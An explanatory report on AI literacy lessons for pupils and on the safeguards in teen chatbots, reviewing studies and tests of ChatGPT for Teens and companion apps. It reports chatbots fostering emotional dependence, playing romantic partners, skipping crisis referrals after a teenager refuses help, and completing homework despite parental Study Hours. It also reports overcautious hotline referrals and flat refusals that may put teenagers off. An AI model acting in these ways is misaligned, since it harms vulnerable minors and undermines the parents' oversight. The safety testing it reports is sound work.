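Many AI literacy lessons begin with a technical skill, spotting a chatbot's mistakes. Amanda Bickerstaff, who runs AI for Education, an organisation that trains teachers and pupils, showed teachers in Charleston, South Carolina, one way to introduce it in August 2026. She asked an AI tool to create a map of the world. It labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa", and dozens of other names were misspelled or gibberish, as Gecker and Bynum report in *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* (2026). Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration for pupils who trust AI too much.

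Charleston's middle- and high-school pupils also take a course on how AI tools work. In one scenario, a pupil asks a chatbot for help with a research paper and may get made-up studies. The course tells pupils to verify every fact and to keep personal information out of their chats, because companies may store the chats or use them to train AI.

The map, which labels Egypt "Sopth", is a memorable way to show that AI makes mistakes, but anyone can spot that error without training. Other errors are harder to spot, such as an invented study that looks just like a real one. The demonstration will also stop working once image tools can spell, and pupils who distrusted AI because of its spelling may then start to trust it.

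*The Lesson of A.I. Literacy Class* (Singer, 2026) describes a longer course that a high school in Newark, New Jersey, began in February 2026 for 18 final-year pupils. In the first session, pupils compared times when they had passively scrolled through a feed with times when they had chosen what to watch. A slide read, "Are you steering the technology or is it steering you?" They then discussed whether a director who uses AI to generate scenes is still the film's author. Later sessions cover how AI tools work, rules for the pupils' own use of them and the laws they would like to see.

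Some educators call such courses a "driver's license" for AI, but school driver education did not reduce crashes in trials. The two Newark teachers say the comparison has limits. They told Singer that pupils will struggle to make truly informed decisions about the risks until chatbots have the equivalent of seat belts and airbags.

Lessons on companion chatbots are usually shorter. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots & Friendship* takes 20 minutes and is for eighth-graders, who are about 13. REMC's *Q1 Life Online STEP 3*, a guide for schools in Michigan, describes the lesson, in which pupils list the qualities of a good friend, suggest why people might talk to a chatbot, and discuss a scenario. They can also fill in a handout called "Am I Your Friend?" By the end they should have thought about what human friendship offers that a chatbot does not. Common Sense Media's 15-minute lesson *AI Chatbots*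 explains why companies design chatbots to sound human.

In MediaSmarts' *Interacting with AI*, a Canadian lesson for grades 7 to 9, pupils test chatbots for risky behaviour. In the longer version, they also write safety rules for a chatbot of their own. This probably teaches them a good deal about how safeguards work, but the rules protect them only when they use that chatbot.

### Skilled use and safe use

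Some lessons aim mainly to help pupils get more out of AI. In *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025), researchers taught pupils in 11 secondary classrooms to write better prompts, the instructions a user gives a chatbot. The pupils got better at this and became more positive about using AI for learning. Brenøe and Thieme plan to randomly assign 74 Swiss schools, with about 2,200 pupils, to have or not have a 90-minute AI workshop before a course on applying for apprenticeships (*Using Generative AI Well*, 2026). They will measure the quality of pupils' applications, their performance in mock interviews and whether they find an apprenticeship.

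Other lessons aim to prevent harm. Common Sense Media says AI literacy "isn't about encouraging AI use" and lists lessons on bias, chatbots, deepfakes and letting AI do one's thinking. *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education* (2025), a review, similarly distinguishes functional literacy, the ability to use AI, from critical literacy, the ability to question it.

Many courses, including Charleston's, teach both skilled use of AI and its risks, but evidence that a course improves pupils' skills is not evidence that it makes them safer. A workshop can make pupils better at getting a chemistry answer from a chatbot without protecting them when they turn to one out of loneliness. A lesson on skilled use might even improve their skills and still increase the time they spend with chatbots.

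### Who pays for the lessons

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer schools training in how to use their own tools, according to Gecker and Bynum. The companies have a clear commercial interest in this, since a teacher who learns on one company's chatbot may well bring it into class. Some schools teach pupils to prompt Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot. Other organisations also fund training, including a local healthcare provider in Utah that gave $500,000 for a team that travelled the state and held more than 150 sessions.

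There is little public evidence on whether AI companies influence what other organisations teach. Internal documents helped researchers learn what tobacco companies wanted their youth programmes to achieve, but researchers have no comparable documents from AI companies. Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told Gecker and Bynum that good AI literacy includes "knowing when not to use it". A company that builds a course around its own product has an obvious reason to leave this out, but schools can check for themselves whether a course covers it.

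Groups that run AI literacy programmes, like companies, can also gain from a good result. Two of the five researchers who evaluated Day of AI Australia's workshops belong to the programme, and its own ethics committee approved the study.

### What pupils learn

AI lessons teach pupils a lot about AI. *The Effects of K-12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026) pooled 57 results from 16 articles and found an average improvement in AI literacy of 0.89 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.24). *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean classrooms* found an overall effect of 0.90 across 64 studies from 2019 to 2023. Most of those studies probably had little to do with chatbots, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022.

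These effects are very large, but pupils who took the i-SAFE internet course made similarly large gains in knowledge of internet safety, and their behaviour hardly changed.

The evidence for such gains can be weak, as it is for the Australian workshops. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed pupils at three schools before and after a single day of lessons. Afterwards, pupils rated their own knowledge of AI higher, and the share who realised that Netflix uses AI rose from 39% to 66%. The study had no control group, and because the surveys were anonymous, the researchers could not match each pupil's answers from before and after. They had 205 usable surveys from before the lessons but only 163 from after.

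In the same survey, before the workshops, 18.5% of pupils said they had shared a deepfake and 7.3% said they had made one, though the definition covered any AI fake of a person, including harmless jokes. Only 34% felt sure what to do if someone made a deepfake of them. Because the second survey came on the same day, it could not show whether pupils went on to make or share fewer deepfakes.

### Two controlled tests of behaviour

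Two studies compared how taught and untaught teenagers behaved when a chatbot, or the person using it, was likely to go wrong. In the more encouraging study, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school worked on six science problems with a chatbot's help. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail, where small groups practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it out and improving it.

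For each problem, the researchers supplied a prompt that pupils could use or replace. Half of the prompts lacked important information, but the pupils did not know that.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the supplied prompt when it was vague | 52% | 67% |
| Used the supplied prompt when it was good | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a vague prompt | 59% | 28% |
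| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for good prompts. Pupils from the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Their responses to questionnaires about AI barely changed and did not predict how well pupils did. Elsewhere, children have often learned to say the right thing without doing it. Here the change appeared in what pupils did, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected it.

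The result is promising but uncertain. The school's timetable determined which classes got the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The analysis did not account for similarities between classmates, and the follow-up was only two days.

AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI* calls the study an "initial proof point" for short training of this kind. The study does provide early evidence that such training leads to better prompts and more follow-up questions. But Clerc and colleagues say they did not try to teach or measure checking facts against outside sources, which is the main advice in Charleston's course, or deciding when not to use AI.

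The second study, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), was randomised but had only 36 participants, all Estonian pupils aged 18 or 19. They were given either a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, or just a short introduction. They then did eight maths puzzles and could accept or reject ChatGPT's answer to each. Four of the answers were wrong.

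Those who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

How much that matters depends on how often the chatbot is wrong:

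wrong decisions = share of answers that are wrong × rate of accepting them + share that are right × rate of rejecting them

In the experiment, where half the chatbot's answers were wrong, pupils who read the full text made the wrong decision 43% of the time and the others 38%. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time and pupils behaved the same way, those figures would be 37% and 21%. Pupils would probably come to trust such a chatbot more, so the real gap might be smaller. Still, as chatbots improve, pupils who are generally suspicious will reject more correct answers and catch fewer wrong ones.

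Puppart and Aru also weakened the study by excluding five pupils who had skimmed the full text in under 30 seconds, because the groups they compared were no longer quite the ones formed by random assignment.

The French pupils may have done better because they had two hours and practised, while the Estonians spent about four minutes reading. Practice also helped some children follow gun-safety rules. But this explanation is only a guess, because the French and Estonian studies tested different skills and the French study didn't assign pupils at random.

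### Trust

It is hard to say how much trust is right, and children have their own ideas about it. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, had 115 children and teenagers aged 8 to 18 build chatbots. Some of the younger ones deliberately made chatbots that gave wrong answers, yet called them trustworthy because they worked as their makers intended. Telling such a child to use only trustworthy chatbots may not steer the child away from inaccurate ones.

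Building AI models may make children more sceptical of devices. Ozturk and colleagues cite research by Druga and Ko in which children who trained their own machine-learning models became more doubtful about what devices can do and gave more of the credit to the people who program them.

The randomised evidence on trust comes from adults. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Australian adults saw a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, saw images, or were in a control group. Their average trust rating for ChatGPT was 2.58 after the animation, 2.84 after the images and 3.17 in the control group. The animation group also said they would be less likely to ask it risky health questions, but no less likely to ask safer ones. Lessons should produce this kind of selective caution, though people may not act as they say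 they will.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), adults played the part of a language model in training, which raised their AI literacy by nearly 0.6 standard deviations compared with a control group. Trust in AI fell in both groups, perhaps because both had heard about AI's limitations. If so, telling people plainly that AI makes mistakes may reduce their trust even if they don't understand much about why it makes them.

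Knowing more about AI can also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done on a task, and those with higher AI literacy overestimated more.

### Whether literate pupils use AI less

No published trial seems to have measured how much children used chatbots after a lesson about AI. Surveys of older students suggest that those with higher AI literacy also use AI more. *Psychological predictors of continued ChatGPT use among university students* cites research linking AI literacy with greater acceptance and use of AI tools. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) argues that literacy leads students to check more and copy less, but does not reduce how much they use AI.

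People who use AI a lot also learn about it by using it, so these surveys cannot show that lessons increase use. The possibility is still worth testing properly because, as with driver education, lessons could make each hour with a chatbot a little safer but fail to make children safer overall if the lessons also led them to use chatbots more.

Some teachers expect that using chatbots in class will make them less appealing to pupils. Mike Kentz, who teaches writing, had pupils interrogate characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. When he offered to repeat the exercise months later, they said it was "old news". In an essay for The Hechinger Report, Kentz compares such controlled exposure to a vaccine that builds resistance to addiction. The early drug lessons drew on much the same idea and mostly failed. Kentz's pupils may also have just been bored with a school assignment.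 He has a financial interest in the approach, since his company sells AI simulations to teachers.

David Nurenberg, an English teacher, makes a more careful case in *'Just Say No' Didn't Keep Teens Off Drugs* (2026). His pupils look for omissions in chatbots' summaries of novels, write arguments against the chatbots' interpretations and check whether the chatbots report sources accurately. He says that his pupils have lost their awe of AI and no longer think it saves much time, because they have to check so much. He also worries that scepticism could turn into cynicism about whether anything is true. The Estonian experiment, where pupils rejected good answers, gives that worry some support.

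### Whether any trial has measured harm

None of these studies measured harm to children, and no published trial of AI literacy lessons appears to have done so. Nobody has shown whether such lessons reduce emotional dependence, self-harm, sexual exploitation or the making of sexual deepfakes.

Research on generative AI in education more broadly is still new. By mid-2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University had counted 52 papers that could show cause and effect, up from 20 in their March review. They still call the evidence on schoolchildren and their teachers sparse, but given the recent growth, better trials may follow soon.

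A planned experiment addresses the question more directly. Chen, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Guiding Adolescents' Appropriate Use of AI for Emotional Support*, have registered a trial with about 500 pupils, 300 of whom will learn how to use AI when they are struggling emotionally. They will track pupils' feelings and grades for several months. If the taught pupils ended up feeling worse, the trial might detect it, as the trials of mental health lessons did.

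According to the registration, a computer will assign pupils individually, but the teaching is grouped into four classes. If whole classes get the same treatment, four is too few for a reliable comparison. In the trial, Chen and colleagues will also teach pupils to use AI for emotional support, which is the opposite of what many safety lessons teach. Common Sense Media, for example, considers chatbots unsafe for children and wants pupils to turn to people for that support. At least one of these approaches is probably wrong for some children, but there is not yet good evidence on which.

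### Knowing it is a machine

A child can know that a chatbot is a program and still treat it as someone. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of 35 studies, describes this as a "dual consciousness". People do something similar when they cry over a character in a film. Lessons about companion chatbots often assume that children become attached partly because they do not understand what they are talking to. This may be true of some young children, but others may become attached even though they understand.

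Adults in relationships with chatbots also know they are talking to a machine. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo point to several studies in which this knowledge did not prevent strong attachments. It may even encourage them. People seem to confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. A 13-year-old who is afraid of being laughed at still has good reason to find that attractive after a lesson on how chatbots work.

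The way a chatbot talks affects how close children feel to it. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15 two written conversations about being ignored in a group project. In one, the chatbot was warm and personal, with lines such as "I've got your back". In the other, it was kind but impersonal and said that AI does not experience feelings.

| Average rating out of 5 | Warm, personal style | Impersonal style |
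|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that children found the two styles similarly helpful, but on these averages the gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust. Children may therefore find the impersonal style less helpful. Children who preferred the warm style also had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than other children. The children most at risk of depending on a chatbot may therefore be the most likely to prefer the warm style.

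The experiment suggests that a company can make children feel less close to a chatbot by changing how it talks, whether or not they have had a lesson about AI. It cannot isolate the effect of the statement about feelings, because the two chatbots also differed in tone and in what they promised. The children were also reading someone else's conversation, which is very different from talking for months to a chatbot that remembers their name.

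### Warnings and reminders

A warning inside an app spares a child from having to remember the advice, but as with a lesson, she still has to believe it and act on it.

Warnings about wrong answers sometimes help adults. Puppart and Aru cite one study in which reminders to verify an AI system's information made people less likely to accept bad advice or reject good advice. In another, people relied less on a system's mistakes after reading a short text explaining that it did worse on unfamiliar data. But TRR 318, a German research group, reports that in two image-classification experiments, urging people to distrust an AI adviser did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. Specific warnings about where a system fails may help more than general calls for distrust because people then know when to doubt it.

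A chatbot can also vary its warning with the answer. Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot's replies included a statement of uncertainty. This works only if those statements appear with the answers that are likely to be wrong, which depends on the company that makes the chatbot, not on the child.

Laws in New York and California require companion chatbots to remind users that they are not human, on the theory that people will become less attached if they remember that their companion cannot feel. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that the evidence does not support this theory, since most users who seek out a companion chatbot already know that it is not human.

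They also think that reminders could hurt some people. A lonely user may feel more alone when told that the one thing that makes her feel supported is not a person. Some users already say that knowing this both comforts and saddens them. The two researchers warn that, in the most extreme cases, a reminder might add to suicidal thoughts by stressing that the companion is out of reach in this world. They mention a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join a chatbot.

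That case is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a reminder contributed to the death. The paper is an opinion piece, and the harm it describes is plausible but unmeasured. Reminders may still be useful for younger children, some of whom may be confused, and for people who use a chatbot for homework and gradually begin confiding in it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not oppose all reminders, and expect them to do less harm in less emotional conversations.

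The same objection may apply to lessons on friendship. A class exercise on what makes human friends special could be painful for a pupil who has none, especially if she has to discuss it in front of the classmates who ignore her. A teacher might notice her distress and talk to her afterwards, which a pop-up cannot do.

Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, says the pair want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. Companies are well placed to help because they can randomly vary the timing and wording of reminders among their users. They would need to measure loneliness and distress as well as time spent in the app, since a reminder that drives a lonely child away from a chatbot may not help her.

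## Safeguards built into chatbots

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which combines most of the safeguards that chatbot companies now use. According to Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it is the same product that adults use, with instructions, filters and settings added when OpenAI believes that a user is aged 13 to 17. Each safeguard can fail in a different way.

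| Safeguard | What it does | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Training and instructions | Make the model answer minors differently | The model keeps to the rules, even late in a long chat |
| Filters | Block messages that another program scores as harmful | The program recognises the harm |
| Crisis referral | Points the user to a hotline, a professional or a trusted adult | The model recognises the crisis, and the user acts |
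| Limits on relationships | Stop the chatbot acting as a partner or close friend | The limits cover friendship as well as romance |
| Age prediction | Decides who gets the other protections | The estimate is right |
| Parental controls | Let a parent set limits and receive alerts | A parent links the accounts, and the alerts arrive |
| Removing a feature | Closes a risky feature to minors | The company knows who is a minor |

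### Training, instructions and filters

A company can change how a model treats minors by writing rules for the model's behaviour and, during training, rewarding answers that follow them. The model also needs information that the user is a minor. The company can include this in a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the conversation starts and the user normally doesn't see.

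A filter is a separate program that scores messages for signs of harmful content, such as sexual material, and blocks those that score above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more innocent ones, such as a question about puberty. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which even the best filter missed about a third of the risky exchanges between young people and AI.

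*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how a system prompt affects the safety of chatbots' replies to teenagers. Researchers from Stanford University and the AI-testing company Vals AI worked with 12 clinicians, who wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. A language model played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with each of 18 chatbots, and another model judged the replies against 22 safety criteria. Half of the 32,555 conversations had no system prompt, and half had one based on OpenAI's rules for under-18s. The prompt gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from other people and avoid romance and emotional dependence.

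| Criterion | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Response to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The prompt worked best against behaviour that it explicitly prohibited. It did not change how often chatbots missed a hint that a teenager was thinking about suicide, probably because an instruction to put safety first does little when the model has not detected the danger.

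The improvement on emotional dependence is also smaller than it looks, because many replies moved only from failing the criterion to partly meeting it. The share that fully met it rose from 4% to 18%.

The overall failure rates exaggerate how often a single conversation goes wrong. The researchers wrote about nine versions of each scenario and counted a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any of them. When they compared versions in which the teenager accepted or declined help, the failure rates were 20% to 24% without the prompt and about 13% with it.

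The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Without the prompt, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With it, they ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The automated judge is a weak point. It matched the clinicians' majority view in 91% of the cases that had one, but most of those cases were about whether a criterion applied. The researchers could compare only 58 cases on the quality of the reply, and agreement was moderate (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect). No teenagers checked whether the simulated teenagers were realistic.

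### When a teenager declines help or pushes back

Teenagers in trouble often turn down help, so Mock and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond when that happens. Whenever a chatbot suggested outside help or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. Because the copies differed only from that reply onward, they could measure its effect.

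Without the prompt, failures on emotional dependence were 17.6 percentage points more common when the teenager declined help than when she accepted it. With the prompt, the difference was 1.6 points. The prompt helped less when a teenager objected to a limit and kept asking.

| Criterion | Rise in failures after pushback, without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a mental illness | 11.8 points | 9.9 points |
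| Advice on medication | 9.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Diagnosing a physical illness | 7.3 points | 4.5 points |
| Help with substance misuse | 11.9 points | 4.0 points |

Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply, and nine of those in the study saved it in full. When the reasoning did not identify a risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but left out some steps the criterion required, 58% failed. The failure rate was 14% when the reasoning included every required step, though those may also have been the easier cases.

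In 6% of cases, the chatbot identified the risk in its reasoning but deliberately skipped or delayed a required step, nearly always because the teenager had refused help. Some of these failures are debatable, because a human counsellor might also wait before mentioning a hotline again, although a chatbot cannot call the next day to check on the teenager.

### Referring a teenager in crisis

Companion chatbots have done badly in crisis tests. Researchers tested 25 consumer chatbots in 75 simulated conversations in which a teenager described suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use. According to Saha and colleagues, companion chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of cases and directed the teenager to relevant support in 10%. About three conversations per chatbot is too few to rank the products, but the failures were so common that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

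ChatGPT does much better, though the teen version is not clearly an improvement. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same 390 mental health prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the teen version launched. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that responses to 201 of the prompts should include a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a professional or some other source of medical help.

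| Replies to those 201 prompts | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Suggested a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a crisis resource of any kind | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts, so it may mean little. The fall in hotline referrals is larger, and most of it came from a few subjects. On depression, for example, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. On suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, although 88% of replies offered some resource in both rounds. On substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused any of these changes.

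The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute requires products to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures (*How we conduct AI risk assessments*), and ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and psychosis or mania. However, the institute's clinicians judged much of ChatGPT's advice sound, and the chatbot generally refused to give dangerous information. The rating depends heavily on how much harm it does to leave out a referral, which nobody has measured.

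Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organization, working with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab, had already given ChatGPT the same rating for mental health support in November 2025. The tests and the product have both changed since, so the two ratings cannot show whether ChatGPT has become safer.

Chatbots can refer users to crisis resources too often. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which called for one. A teenager who sees a hotline number after every question may stop reading it.

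A flat refusal can also do harm. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) asked 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people to assess chatbots' replies. They thought some replies that looked appropriate could do harm. They preferred replies that explained the risks, asked about the situation and led the young person towards someone they trusted. Cha and colleagues argue that a refusal may put off a teenager already reluctant to ask for help. This is expert opinion about single replies, and most of the team worked at Microsoft, which makes a chatbot. But the argument is plausible, since a girl who finally mentions that she is being abused may not mention it again if the chatbot says it can't discuss it.

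By this standard, one change to ChatGPT looks like a step backwards. Before the launch, nearly all of its replies to the crisis prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, compared with 13% afterwards.

### Limits on romance and friendship

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT refused requests for romantic or sexual role-play both before and after the launch, but it sometimes played a romantic partner when the cues were less direct.

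The limit on friendship was much weaker. The institute tried 168 prompts on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most replies hardly changed after the launch. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they were talking to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, but rarely did so when the concern was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

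Some of the institute's other objections are less convincing. For example, it objects that phrases such as "I understand" imply feelings, but few teenagers are likely to become attached to a chatbot because of a phrase that also appears in customer service emails.

These results seem to conflict with those of Mock and colleagues, whose prompt sharply reduced failures on emotional dependence. One possible reason is that ChatGPT already had some protections for teenagers before August, so the new version had less to change. The standards also differ, so a reply that declines a romance but offers to keep chatting as friends might partly meet Mock's criterion and still fail the institute's.

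Companies may be reluctant to make their chatbots less friendly, because they could lose young users to a rival. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, young people more often preferred the warm, personal chatbot, while parents chose the impersonal one more often than their children did. Only 27 of the 284 young people wanted to talk to neither. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that ChatGPT for Teens has settings that make it warmer and more enthusiastic.

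Kim and colleagues measured preferences and impressions, not harm. They cite a longer study in which people felt a stronger bond with a warm chatbot than with an impersonal one after a week of use. The longer study is closer to real use, but a stronger bond is not necessarily harmful, and neither study shows that an impersonal chatbot is better for a lonely child.

### Age prediction

Most of these protections apply only if the company knows that the user is a child. OpenAI asks ChatGPT users for a date of birth, then looks for signs that it is false. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals, including the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If the system estimates that a user is under 18, it turns on the teen protections. Adults it misjudges can remove the protections by sending a selfie or an identity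 document to Persona, an outside company that checks ages.

OpenAI admits that its age-detection system "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) reports that the system placed some adults in the teen version soon after OpenAI introduced it in January 2026. The institute found the opposite error when its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then wrote about 1,000 prompts over seven days as young teenagers. The testers mentioned middle school and even said that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged their age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

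The test was small, and a week may be too short for a system that relies partly on patterns of use. Still, the test shows that a child can state her age in a chat without receiving the protections. Information apparently doesn't pass between the model that writes the replies and the system that sets the account's age, or at least not quickly.

Some errors in estimating users' ages are unavoidable, because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old may use ChatGPT in much the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 accounts registered to adults belong to children. A system that identifies 80% of the children and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would flag 80 children and 45 adults, and miss 20 children. OpenAI could flag fewer adults by requiring stronger evidence, but it would then miss more children.

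OpenAI is also likely to hear much more about adults wrongly placed in the teen version, who have a reason to complain, than about teenagers wrongly placed in the adult version, who have a reason to keep quiet. The parents of a 14-year-old in the adult version may see ChatGPT reply to her as a child and assume that the protections are on. They can check the age category in the account's settings.

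Even when ChatGPT estimates a user's age correctly, it only classifies the user as an adult or a minor. The institute detected no difference in how it treated 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

### Parental controls

To use ChatGPT's parental controls, a parent must invite the teenager to link accounts, and the teenager must accept. Either can undo the link at any time, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. A linked parent can block ChatGPT at certain hours, change some settings and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of serious danger, such as suicide or an eating disorder. Parents cannot read the conversations. This protects the teenager's privacy and may make some teenagers more willing to link accounts, but it leaves parents dependent on the alerts.

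The alerts did not work well in the institute's tests. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each one to a parent's account and described a crisis explicitly for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. Two other accounts, on which testers had discussed mental health for weeks, produced four alerts in total, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure. The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

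OpenAI disputes this. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports. It also told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The accounts that produced alerts had been in use for much longer than the new ones, so the tests cannot fully separate the effect of an account's history from the effect of this delay. But the institute says that some of the silent accounts had been linked for more than three hours, and the delay cannot explain an alert that arrived three days late. OpenAI added the three-hour rule to its help pages only after it reviewed the institute's findings, so parents would not have known about it. (OpenAI is also one of Common Sense Media's funders, which gives the group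 a reason to be gentle with the company rather than harsh.)

A teenager could easily get round both Quiet Hours, which block ChatGPT overnight or at other times the parent chooses, and Study Hours, which are supposed to make it tutor instead of giving answers. When testers asked ChatGPT to do their homework, it often suggested its tutoring mode. If they ignored the suggestion, it completed the assignment every time (80 out of 80), compared with about 80% of the time before the launch.

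A larger problem is that few parents may ever switch the controls on. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures for ChatGPT, but Snap has given some for Snapchat, an older product. In January 2024 its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a US Senate hearing that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and that about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their account to a parent's. ChatGPT's controls may be more popular, since parents have heard much about the dangers of chatbots. But if ChatGPT's rate were also 2%, even a perfect alert system would reach the parents of only one in 50 teenagers in crisis, and those parents would probably already be paying attention.

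The institute says that when its testers made similar disclosures to some AI mental health apps for teenagers, a parent or guardian received a phone call within 15 minutes. Doing the same for ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users would require a much larger operation, as well as a way to avoid calling parents who are the source of the danger.

### Removing a feature

If a company cannot make a feature safe for children, it can block their access to it. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users it believed to be under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters, though they could still use the characters in other ways, such as making stories. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls, though teenagers could still use its general assistant.

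Removing the feature for children is the simplest of these safeguards to understand and probably the most reliable for the children it reaches, because it doesn't depend on a model recognising a crisis partway through a chat. But the company still has to know which users are children, and teenagers who used the feature harmlessly or found it comforting lose it too. Some of them may have moved to a service with fewer protections, as some teenagers may have switched from vapes to cigarettes when San Francisco banned flavours. No published study appears to have followed Character.AI's young users to see where they went or whether they were better off.

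### Small apps and open-weight models

Children who switch chatbots have many others to choose from. A small company can build a companion app by paying to use another company's model and writing its own system prompt. The app won't have age checks, parental alerts or crisis procedures unless the small company builds them.

Mock and colleagues tested the 18 models directly rather than through products such as ChatGPT for Teens, so their results without a system prompt roughly show how an app would behave if its maker added nothing to the model. Those results suggest that the app's safety would depend mostly on which model the maker chose. A companion app might be less safe still, because its maker may instruct the model to be affectionate and keep the user talking.

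The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model itself, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. Any safeguards trained into the model come with it, but other people can weaken them with further training. Filters, age prediction and parental alerts are usually part of the service built around a model, so the download doesn't include them. Few 12-year-olds are likely to set up such a model themselves. They are more likely to use one through an app whose maker chose it because it was cheap or had fewer restrictions. For a child who uses such an app, a lesson about AI may be the only protection available, even if it is a weak one.

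### Evidence on harm

No published study appears to show that any chatbot safeguard has reduced self-harm, sexual exploitation, emotional dependence or any other real harm to children. Mock and colleagues used simulated teenagers, the institute's testers posed as teenagers, and Kim and colleagues asked real teenagers to read short transcripts. The best results show that a safeguard can make a chatbot's replies safer. Safer replies should help some children, but nobody knows how many or how much.

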